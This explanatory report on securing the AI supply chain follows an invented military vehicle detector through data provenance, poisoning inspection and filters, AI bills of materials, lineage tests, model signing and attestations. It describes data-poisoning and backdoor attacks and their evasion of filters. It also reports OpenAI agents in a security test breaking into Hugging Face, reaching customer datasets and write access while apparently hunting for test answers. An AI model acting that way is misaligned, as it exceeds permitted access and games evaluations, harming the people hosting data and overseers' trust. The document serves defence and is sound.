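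Records for bought imagery may also need fields for map position and viewing angle. The Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for geographic data, was still at an early stage of its work on provenance at the start of 2026. It invited comments until 9 February on the charter for a proposed group that would discuss a common approach (OGC, 2026).

### Content credentials for images

Some of the record can be stored inside the image file as content credentials, which are signed details of the picture's origin and editing. A camera that supports them calculates a hash of the picture, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the result. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a signed note of the change. A buyer can check the signatures and whether the picture still matches its recorded history.

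NSA recommends content credentials but cautions that they can't show whether a picture is "true". A camera that hasn't been tampered with will still produce a picture with valid credentials when it is pointed at a decoy tank. The camera's signature also doesn't cover a label that somebody adds later in a separate file, so labels need their own signatures. Many programs drop the credentials when they save an image, so missing credentials are only weak evidence of tampering.

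### Receipt and quarantine

When the 60,000 bought images arrive, the force calculates a hash for each one and compares it with the seller's list. It then signs the whole delivery, as NSA advises, so that it can later show what it received. The force can't detect changes made before publication by comparing hashes, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges, so if someone altered 250 of the images before the seller calculated its hashes, all 60,000 will still match.

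For later changes, NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, which is a log that people can add to but can't rewrite unnoticed. A common way to build one is to calculate each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. Changing entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every hash after it. Anyone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the force and the contractor should each keep a copy of the latest hash. When the contractor permanently crops or flips an image, it adds the result as a new entry and documents the change.

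The data stays on an isolated system until screening is over. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends automated scans there for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Reviewers should also look for obvious errors, missing features, duplicates and an uneven spread of examples. The Centre warns them not to introduce bias when correcting these problems.

### How many items to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of the quarantined images by eye. If a share $p$ of the images is bad, and inspectors recognise every bad image they see, one random check fails to find any with probability $1-p$, and $n$ checks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one is

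$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 250 altered images among 60,000, $p$ is about 0.42%, and 300 checks have a 71% chance of finding one. To reach 95%, the force needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This comes to about 718 checks, or four hours' work at 20 seconds an image.

If 250 of 10 million documents are altered, the same calculation gives about 120,000 checks. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year for one person. In both cases the inspectors have to check about 1.2% of the collection, so their work grows in proportion to its size. The attacker's work may not grow at all, since extra clean text did little to stop the attack in the experiments with 250 documents. Those experiments used language models, and the number of altered examples needed for an image model could be quite different.

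The least realistic assumption is that inspectors recognise a bad image whenever they see one. If they recognise it with probability $r$, $p$ in the formula should be replaced by $rp$. The force then needs about 1,437 checks to reach 95% if $r$ is one half, and about 7,190 if $r$ is one tenth. If the alteration is invisible to people, $r$ is zero and inspection will not find it.

A sample of 718 contains three of the 250 bad images on average, which leaves 247 in the data. The force should trace those three through the register to a camera operator, a date or a labeller, and then examine everything with the same origin. Suppose one worker labelled 5,000 of the 200,000 images and deliberately mislabelled 300 of them. If the force already suspects that worker, checking 49 of their labels at random gives a 95% chance of finding an error. Without a record of who labelled what, it would need to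 check nearly 2,000 images from the whole dataset for the same chance.

Sampling is a practical way to catch visible faults in the bought images if they affect a few hundred items or more. It is much less reliable when fewer are affected. If only 100 of the 60,000 images were altered, 718 checks would miss all of them about 30% of the time. For collections of millions of documents, people can still check samples from a suspicious source, but software has to do the general screening.

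### What automated filters find and miss

A filter can examine every item, but first it needs some way to recognise poison. One approach relies on the fact that poisoned examples have to teach the same false lesson repeatedly, which may leave a pattern across the dataset even if each example looks normal. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, built a filter for images with accompanying text on this principle. It uses existing public models to turn every image and text into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers. For each image $i$ it finds the $k$ most similar images (they used 10) and measures how closely their texts resemble the text of $i$:

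$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_i} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

$N_i$ is the set of similar images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the texts, and sim measures similarity. A picture of a tank with the text "civilian lorry" would score low if most similar pictures had the text "tank". The filter makes five other measurements of this kind, such as how often a phrase recurs, and looks for items that seem suspicious on several rankings.

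Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 attack set-ups. On average it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of three older filters removed only 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack's success rate was at most 1% on models trained on data from the newer filter.

These averages are impressive, but some of the failures matter a lot for the invented case. The 250 altered images would be about 0.4% of the purchase, and when Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. In another attack, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, slightly higher than the 93.1% without filtering. Apparently, a few missed examples can be enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker who knows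 the filter can also adapt to it, and in one test of this, the filter found only 12.7% of the poison.

The filter removes examples even when there is nothing to find. It removed 5 to 10% of the examples in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of those in a mixture of sources. At the 20% rate, the force would lose 40,000 of its 200,000 images. A filter can flag rare but genuine examples, so the lost images might include the winter scenes that the force bought to fill a gap. People should look at a sample of the flagged images, and count all of them by season and vehicle type, before the contractor deletes anything. Li and colleagues caution that a removal doesn't prove bad intent by whoever supplied the data.

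Text filters have similar trouble detecting subtle poison. Draganov and colleagues found that a check on word frequencies and a review by an AI model each caught every example of a standard backdoor. On their own subtler poison, neither method flagged more than 6% of the examples, even when the reviewing model had a full description of the attack. Both methods flagged clean data at about the same rate, so they did little better than chance. The researchers didn't formally test human reviewers, but they thought the examples looked harmless, which suggests that $r$ in the inspection formula may be close to zero for poison of this kind.

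*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four filters on fine-tuning examples from outside contributors. The poisoned examples read like ordinary, relevant questions and answers, and most filter settings found none of them. The best setting missed the majority and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

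NSA calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods for now. Filtering is still worth doing because it removes the cruder attacks and much of the data that is bad by accident. The force has to rely on controlling who can add or label data to protect against poisoned data that neither people nor filters recognise. In the invented case, it would do better to focus on the seller and the labelling firm than on a second filter.

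Both sets of guidance also suggest training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. If a model trained without the bought images handles one type of lorry quite differently from the others, those images are worth checking again. The comparison is expensive, though, and like other tests it can easily miss a backdoor.

### Releasing the data to training

The contractor releases the accepted data as a numbered version, say 1.0, with a list of every file and label with its hash. The register should also show what the screening removed, why, and who approved the release. Any later correction, even to a single label, produces a new version, and the person who made it signs the change. NSA advises checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the contractor should abort the run and audit the whole database.

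The training log records which version of the data each model was trained on, so if a camera operator later proves unreliable, the force can find every model trained on that operator's images.

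## Finding out which model you have been given

The source register covers the images and labels, but not the data used to train the base model. The force has only the contractor's word for which base model it is. A supplier can build a product on another developer's model in several ways, and the buyer may see no sign of it.

Most often, the supplier fine-tunes a published model and sells the result under a new name. A supplier can also merge models by averaging their weights, so the product has more than one parent model. In distillation, the supplier trains its own model on another model's outputs, which copies that model's behaviour but not its weights. A reseller may do no training and just pass users' questions to another firm's model.

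In 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, launched Composer 2 as its own new model without naming the model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor executives later acknowledged they had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot backed this explanation through its Kimi account and said Cursor had used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

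The two companies agree on the model's lineage, and neither alleged theft. So a buyer that checked only whether Cursor had the right to sell the product would have found nothing wrong, and could have unknowingly broken its own rules if they barred certain foreign models.

### The fields of an AI bill of materials

A buyer can ask the supplier to declare the lineage in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components that lets security staff check quickly whether a newly found flaw affects them. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose a basic set of fields. For the two models in the invented case, the contractor might fill them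 in like this:

| Field | Vehicle detector | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | vehicle-detector | general-vision |
| Version | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Other identifiers | Number in the force's list of approved models | Web address of the release |
| Integrity reference | Hash of the weights file | Hash of the weights file |
| Licence | Contract with the force | Open licence that allows military use |
| Supplier | Contractor | Public download site |
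| Origin | Contractor | Publisher |
| Lineage | general-vision 3.2 | Unknown |
| Documentation | Contractor's test report | Publisher's description and test results |
| Role | Fine-tuned model | Base model |

The supplier is whoever delivered the model, and the origin is whoever trained or first published it. An AIBOM for Composer 2 would list Cursor as the product's origin and Kimi K2.5 under lineage. Kimi K2.5 would also have its own column, with Moonshot as its origin and probably Fireworks AI as its supplier. Names are a poor guide because companies reuse and shorten them, but the hash identifies the exact file.

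Each dataset also needs an entry. The contractor can copy most of the details for the images from the source register. The labels and the base model's training data are harder:

| Field | Labels for the 200,000 images | Base model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Name | vehicle-labels | Unknown |
| Version or date | 1.0 | Unknown |
| Location | Private, on the contractor's server | Unknown |
| Integrity reference | Hash of the label file | None |
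| Sensitivity | Sensitive but unclassified | Unknown |
| Licence | Force owns the labels | Unknown |
| Supplier | Labelling subcontractor | Unknown |
| Creator | Labelling subcontractor | Publisher |
| Origin | Workers labelling by hand | Public web, according to the publisher |
| Lineage | None; first version | Unknown |
| Country of origin | Two countries, from the work log | Unknown |
| Processing history | Second firm relabelled a tenth | Unknown |

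Friedman and Leiserson regard the last four fields as harder to standardise. A dataset from the open web may have no single country of origin, for example, and its current holder may not know how an earlier holder cleaned it. They also want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". The right-hand column is therefore useful even though it is nearly empty, because it shows the force where it must rely on testing.

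None of their fields is specifically for labels, so the contractor has to list the label file as a separate dataset, as here, or the AIBOM will omit half of what the model learned from. A complete AIBOM also needs a full SBOM, which in this case would cover the code that loads the weights and prepares the images.

### Formats and official minimum contents

Suppliers mostly exchange these lists in SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a format hosted by the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, develops with the standards body Ecma International. Both formats have fields for models, datasets, provenance, lineage and licences. In SPDX 3.0, the supplier makes separate records for the model and the dataset and joins them with a typed link such as "trainedOn". In CycloneDX, the supplier lists the model as a component, attaches a model card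 (a summary of its uses and test results) and can name its ancestors under "pedigree".

The separate links in SPDX suit a force that wants to search many systems for one bad dataset, while CycloneDX keeps the facts about one model together. The choice of format probably matters less than getting every supplier to fill in the same fields.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to settle which fields suppliers should include in a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. Its experts worked from August 2025 to February 2026, and CISA and its partners released the guidance in May as a set of minimum elements. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the text and expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The guidance has 48 fields, grouped into seven clusters according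 to the procurement site SamSearch (*CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials*).

These fields supplement the general list for software, so a buyer who asks for only one of the two lists will get an incomplete record. CISA, NSA, the FBI and partner agencies updated the general list on 29 July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises starting with the general elements for any type of software and notes that AI may need more.

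The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), describes the G7 guidance as voluntary, though it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list of "minimum elements" that nobody has to provide can't serve as a minimum. They also find fields such as "security controls" so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in differently. Their list of 21 fields for legislation is shorter and clearer, but they too only ask officials to consider it, so buyers have no agreed minimum to demand.

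### The US Army's attempt

The US Army had already tried to get such records from its suppliers. In 2023 Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said the service was "toying with the notion of an AI BOM", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. That August he asked companies at a conference in Georgia for their views. He promised that the Army didn't want their intellectual property and wouldn't reverse engineer their algorithms to put them out of business, Demarest reported in the trade publication C4ISRNET.

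The Army also issued a request for information (RFI) asking industry how to produce AIBOMs automatically for Project Linchpin, its programme for building and deploying AI in intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. According to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, the AIBOM would have contained an SBOM, a description of the model and its training data, and the lineage of that data.

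Companies objected that this would expose their trade secrets. On 22 April 2024, Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card" instead. C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024) quotes him as saying the card would give "certain stats about the algorithm, its intended usage" and similar facts, and would be less threatening to companies. According to Breaking Defense's *'AI-BOM' bombs*, the Army planned to build up its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data.

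Trail of Bits, a security company, made the opposite complaint that the proposed AIBOM would leave out too much. It wanted the record to include the labelling procedure, every transformation of the data and the specialised hardware, since processors can have flaws too. It also pointed out that a list of components can't show whether an attacker controlled the order in which the model saw its training data. If the supplier builds on a hosted model, a third party may control the training stages where the information must be collected. Even a complete list would be of limited use without a database of known AI weaknesses to compare it with, like the databases that make SBOMs useful for ordinary software.

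These are good reasons not to treat an AIBOM as a security audit, but they don't support replacing it with a summary card. The Army couldn't have identified a product's base model from either of Bang's examples of the card's contents, or from in-house checks for poisoned data.

### Why suppliers keep the record or withhold it

Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest AI companies treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They partly blame weak incentives. Without an agreed minimum, a supplier can't tell whether its record will satisfy the next customer, and it may have to supply similar facts in several forms. Tool makers don't know what to build either, which keeps the work manual and expensive.

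Suppliers can also use an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) themselves, to find out which of their products contain a faulty component and to answer customers' questions more cheaply. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AIBOMs internally already, possibly because it expects government requirements.

As a first step, they suggest requiring suppliers to keep an inventory and answer questions from it without handing it over. This partly answers the trade secret objection, but the buyer has to trust that the inventory exists and is accurate. The objection also seems weaker for some fields than for others. A list of training sources could help a competitor, whereas a dataset's hash reveals almost nothing to anyone who doesn't already have a copy. Naming the base model reveals one fact, which the buyer may be able to check without the supplier's help.

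### Comparing weights

If the buyer has the weights of both the product and a possible parent, it can compare them directly. Each layer of a neural network contains many hidden units, each with its own weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in another that was trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally keeps the units in the same order.

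Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and check whether the partners are in the same position. For a layer of $h$ units, where unit $i$ has a partner $d_i$ places away, they calculate

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if every unit's partner is in the same place, and near 0 if the matching is random. With only ten units, a perfect result would occur by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The researchers convert the result into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

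Researchers compared 21 language models of the same design (210 pairs). For all 69 related pairs, the two best versions of their test gave p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The tester can set the false alarm rate by choosing which p-values count as a match. If the force uses any p-value below 0.001, about one unrelated pair in a thousand will look related. Two models they trained on the same data from different random starts didn't look related, so sharing training data doesn't cause a false alarm.

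A dishonest supplier could defeat this simple test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that matches the units of the two models twice, each time using a different set of weights. A supplier would have to shuffle both sets in the same way, so if both matchings show the same shuffle, the models are related. This version identified every related pair, even after the researchers had retrained one layer at a time from scratch. Its results aren't exact p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed much as exact p-values would be.

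### Comparing answers

A buyer cannot compare the weights of a hosted model, but can give two models the same prompts and compare their outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models random openings of text and count how often the models choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the researchers repeat the comparison with control models known not to be parents of the model being tested.

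Suppose that a product agrees with the suspected parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40%, and with the closest control model on 900, or 30%. The standard test for a difference between two shares gives

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.30}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65 / 3000}} \approx 8.1$$

0.35 is the average of the two shares, and 0.65 is the remainder. Chance alone would produce a value this high far less than once in a million tries. The product is therefore significantly closer to the suspect than to the control, but this doesn't prove that it descends from the suspect, because the two could have been trained on similar data.

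The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90% of the true parents, and 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct. The choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct identifications fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Using more prompts found more parents but also produced more false matches, because the method began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

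This method did much worse in a later, harder trial. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested 770 pairs of models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, including merged and distilled ones. Nikolić and colleagues' method detected only 19 of the 98 related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. Much of the difference came from chat templates, the standard text that a chatbot's software puts around each question. When the researchers removed the templates, the best of the older methods detected about 82% of related pairs.

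Their own method, Stemma, detected 86 of the 98. It uses multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent gives a wrong answer that few other models would choose. The tester picks 40 of these and puts each to the product with the options in four different orders. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 made the same choice as its parent on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10, which is what random guessing among four options would give. When the researchers changed the product's instructions or let it look up documents, as a real supplier might, Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs, again with 1% false alarms.

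Zhang, Safronov and Martin didn't test their method against a supplier trying to hide a model's lineage. Their questions come mainly from a public collection, so such a supplier could train its model to answer them differently. A force could make this harder by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

### Traces of training order

Language models predict examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. A publisher that recorded the order of its training examples can therefore check whether a suspect model predicts the later ones better. If the publisher shuffled the examples at random before training, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, whatever data it was trained on.

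In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested over 40 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose publishers had released their training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many examples. With a correlation $r$ and $n$ examples, the strength of the evidence is roughly $r\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples gives 1, which chance would equal or exceed about one time in six. Over a million examples, the same correlation gives 10, which chance would practically never produce.

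The researchers also found an error in a public record, of a kind that could make an AIBOM wrong without anyone lying. The documentation for one widely used Pythia model lists the deduplicated version of its dataset, but the traces of training order strongly suggest that the publisher trained it on the version with duplicates.

A defence buyer will rarely be able to run this test itself, because most companies don't release their training data or the order in which the model was trained on it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

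### Heavy retraining and distillation

Comparing weights still works well after further training. Zhu and colleagues identified the parent of a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the parent. Traces of training order also remain, but they become fainter. After one OLMo model had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers had to query it with 256 million tokens to get a p-value below one in 10,000.

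Answers change more easily, so comparing them doesn't always identify a model's parent. In experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, the true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases on one set of models and 89% on the other. In the remaining cases another model was more similar, and asking more questions wouldn't have corrected that. Zhu and colleagues found that a coding model's outputs differed more from those of its parent than two unrelated models' outputs did.

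Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights inherits none of the teacher's, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count the two as independent. The test for training order would probably fail too, or need far more queries, because the student never saw the teacher's examples in their original order. Comparing answers is more promising, since a student learns by copying the teacher's answers. But Stemma's overall score doesn't separate distilled models from the others, so it is uncertain how much a force could rely on it here.

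The number of suspects also matters. If a force compares a product with 50 unrelated base models and each comparison has a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

This assumes the errors are independent. A match should therefore lead the force to question the supplier, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using their score as the only basis for an accusation. No match means only that the product doesn't appear to descend from the models the force tested.

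Comparing weights is the natural choice for the invented vehicle detector, because the contractor delivers the file and anyone can download the base model. The published trials mostly used language models, so the force should first try the method on image models whose lineage it already knows. A match would support the contractor's claim about the base model, but wouldn't rule out that the contractor had merged in a second parent model. With a hosted chatbot, the force can only compare answers. A Stemma check takes about 38 seconds once the questions are ready, so the force could repeat it daily to look for signs that the supplier has switched models.

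## Proving that model files and training records are genuine

The contractor has delivered the vehicle detector's weights, a settings file and the code that prepares each image. The force has confirmed which base model the detector came from by comparing weights. It still needs to know whether the files are safe to open, whether they are the ones the contractor released, and how much of the training log it can trust.

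### Files that run code when opened

Many model files use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and those instructions can start other programs. Python runs them while loading the file, so harmful code can run before anyone uses the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can also put harmful code in the scripts that install a model or prepare its inputs.

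In 2024, researchers at the software company JFrog found about 100 models containing harmful code on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, though some may have been other researchers' experiments. Hugging Face scans uploads, but in February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. The Australian guidance cites 2025 research showing that such files still get past the checks on popular sites.

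Weight-only formats remove this risk from the weights file. A file in safetensors, the most common of these formats, starts with a list of the tables of weights and their sizes, followed by the numbers. The loading program only copies numbers into memory. A 2023 audit by Trail of Bits found no serious flaw that would let a safetensors file run code. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, safer formats and loading settings rarely have significant downsides.

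Restricted loading settings offer weaker protection than safe file formats. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, can load a pickle file in a restricted mode that should accept only weights. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let a specially made file run code anyway, which they had already fixed in a newer version. A force that accepts only safetensors files doesn't depend on that restriction working.

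A safe weights file does not protect users who run harmful code from elsewhere in the package. On 7 May 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face, with OpenAI's description copied word for word and a separate, malicious loading script added. According to Hive Security (2026), it had over 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and became the site's top trending model. The script stole information from Windows computers that ran it, but the number of victims is unknown. The force should load the detector on an isolated machine, using code that its own engineers have reviewed.

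A weight-only format also doesn't protect the weights from tampering. If someone swaps the detector's weights for a version with the blue diamond backdoor, the new file is still valid safetensors and opens without a warning. Attackers can store pieces of malware among the weights too, although another program then has to extract and run them.

### Signing and checking a model

The force can detect a swap made after release if the contractor signs the package. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, present as suitable for models of any format or size. The specification followed in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that would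 work like this for the vehicle detector:

1. The contractor's signing program calculates a hash for every file in the package.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the signature and manifest in a separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
5. The force recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
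6. The force checks the signature, and that the signer is the party it expected.

One signature covers the whole manifest, so if an attacker changes the settings file, the check fails even if the weights are untouched. Raising the confidence setting from 0.5 to 0.99, for example, could make the detector miss most vehicles without any change to the weights. The check takes little time, since a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can hash a 100-gigabyte model in 100 seconds.

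The contractor can sign with a key it already has, a certificate from its own organisation, or Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids the need to store a private key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a company email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and expires after about ten minutes. The signing program discards the private key after use.

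Sigstore then records the signing in a public append-only log. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

To confirm that the contractor's entry is in the log, the force recalculates the final hash using one neighbouring hash from each level. A log of $N$ entries has about $\log_2 N$ levels, so 30 hashes are enough for a billion entries. The signing program makes this check automatically, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains. The same page advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise, which is how the contractor could discover that a thief had signed a model with its account.

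The last step in the list is easy to get wrong because a signature can be valid and still belong to the wrong party. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI tool could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have passed every mathematical check. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require the receiver to state the expected identity and the service that confirms it. The force should get both from the contract, not from the download page.

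A public log would reveal that a defence contractor had signed something, and when. A ministry would probably prefer a private Sigstore system or its own certificates, which the specification also supports. Outsiders couldn't spot misuse in that case, so the ministry itself would have to monitor the log.

Developers can sign datasets too. A SciPy conference abstract (2025) proposes putting models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. C2PA, the body behind content credentials, suggests in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* storing a dataset's hash in a credential and using it to verify that no poisoning attack has modified the data. The hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed.

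Signed models still need a malware scan, because a careless or hostile publisher can sign a bad file. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing specification, says Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Signing will be more useful as more sites adopt the specification.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in gave anyone who had downloaded a model from the site reason to wonder whether their copy was still the publisher's version.

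Hugging Face gave the first official answer on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), and had verified that its published software was clean. The finding about the software was stronger, because for the models the company reported only that it had found no sign of a change, while part of its investigation was still under way.

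According to a later, more detailed timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The agents seem to have been looking for answers to the test, so they had little reason to alter anyone's model.

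The agents might have been able to make some changes, however. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a secondary account based on the published reports, Dubach notes that they reached a small set of Hugging Face's source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped. Dubach warns against merging these facts into one reassuring sentence, since finding no unauthorised release doesn't mean nobody had the access to make one. The published accounts don't say whether those permissions extended to the models customers had uploaded.

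Suppose the contractor had downloaded the base model on 12 July, while the agents were inside. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the file was altered, but the contractor would be relying on Hugging Face's investigation. The contractor could rely on it less by comparing the file's hash with one recorded before 9 July, when the campaign began. A hash shown on the site would be weaker evidence, since an intruder might have changed that too.

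A publisher's signature would be better, provided the publisher kept the key elsewhere. It would also help against a simpler risk, the theft of an access token, which is a password for programs. A thief could use the token to upload a new file under the publisher's name but couldn't sign it with the publisher's key. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

### Signed records of each step

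A signature on the finished package covers the delivered files but not how the contractor made them. Attestations can cover that. An attestation is a signed statement that somebody carried out a step, such as a training run, in a stated way on stated inputs. Two frameworks from ordinary software can be used to write them. The first, in-toto, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, provides a common format. The second, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), specifies what the record of a build should contain and grades how hard that record is to falsify.

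For the vehicle detector, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Inputs, each with its hash | Output, with its hash | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Images 1.0 | Labels 1.0 | Labelling subcontractor |
| Fine-tuning | Images 1.0, labels 1.0, base model, training code | Weights | Training platform |
| Packaging | Weights, settings, image-preparing code | Delivered package | Contractor |

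Each step's input hash must match the output hash from the earlier step. If someone changed 300 labels after the subcontractor had signed them, the label hash recorded at fine-tuning would not match the one the subcontractor signed. With in-toto, the force can also specify in advance the required steps and whose key may sign each one.

An open-source project from Google and OpenSSF, described on Ecosyste.ms, aims to let users check such claims instead of trusting the trainer. In practice, users can check who signed the record and whether its hashes match, but they still have to trust the signer about what happened during the training step. If the training program reads a second, secret folder of images and leaves it out of the record, the signature will still be valid.

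SLSA reduces this problem by changing who writes the record. At level 1, the supplier only has to provide one. At level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs it. At level 3, the platform must also keep its signing key out of reach of the people running the build. This makes it much harder for a contractor's engineer to falsify the record, though the platform's operator still could. Even at level 3, the specification requires only a best effort to list every input, so a SLSA record is good evidence that the contractor used dataset 1.0 but much weaker evidence that it used nothing else.

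These records take little work to make, and the amount barely depends on the model's size. The tools for AI are less mature than those for software. In mid-2025 the OpenSSF specification only reserved a place for details such as training data sources, and its developers were working on them with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a path towards tamper-proof records of how developers made a model. Ngo, a Microsoft author, recommends updating the bill of materials at each stage and signing it, so that it can serve as one of these records.

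### Repeating the training run

The most direct way to check a training record is to train the model again. The contractor would hand over the images, labels, code, settings and base model, and a second team would repeat the run and compare the hashes of the two models. If the hashes match, the listed inputs are enough to produce these exact weights, and the force no longer has to trust the contractor's log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar check, the reproducible build, in which users assemble a model from its components and compare it against a published hash.

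Two honest runs usually give slightly different weights, however. Computers round each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how the program divides the work. A different order can change how the total is rounded, and training carries each small difference into the next step. By the end, the two models will have different hashes, even though they may behave almost identically.

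Engineers can fix the order of the additions, though this slows the computation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this for models in use. They gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

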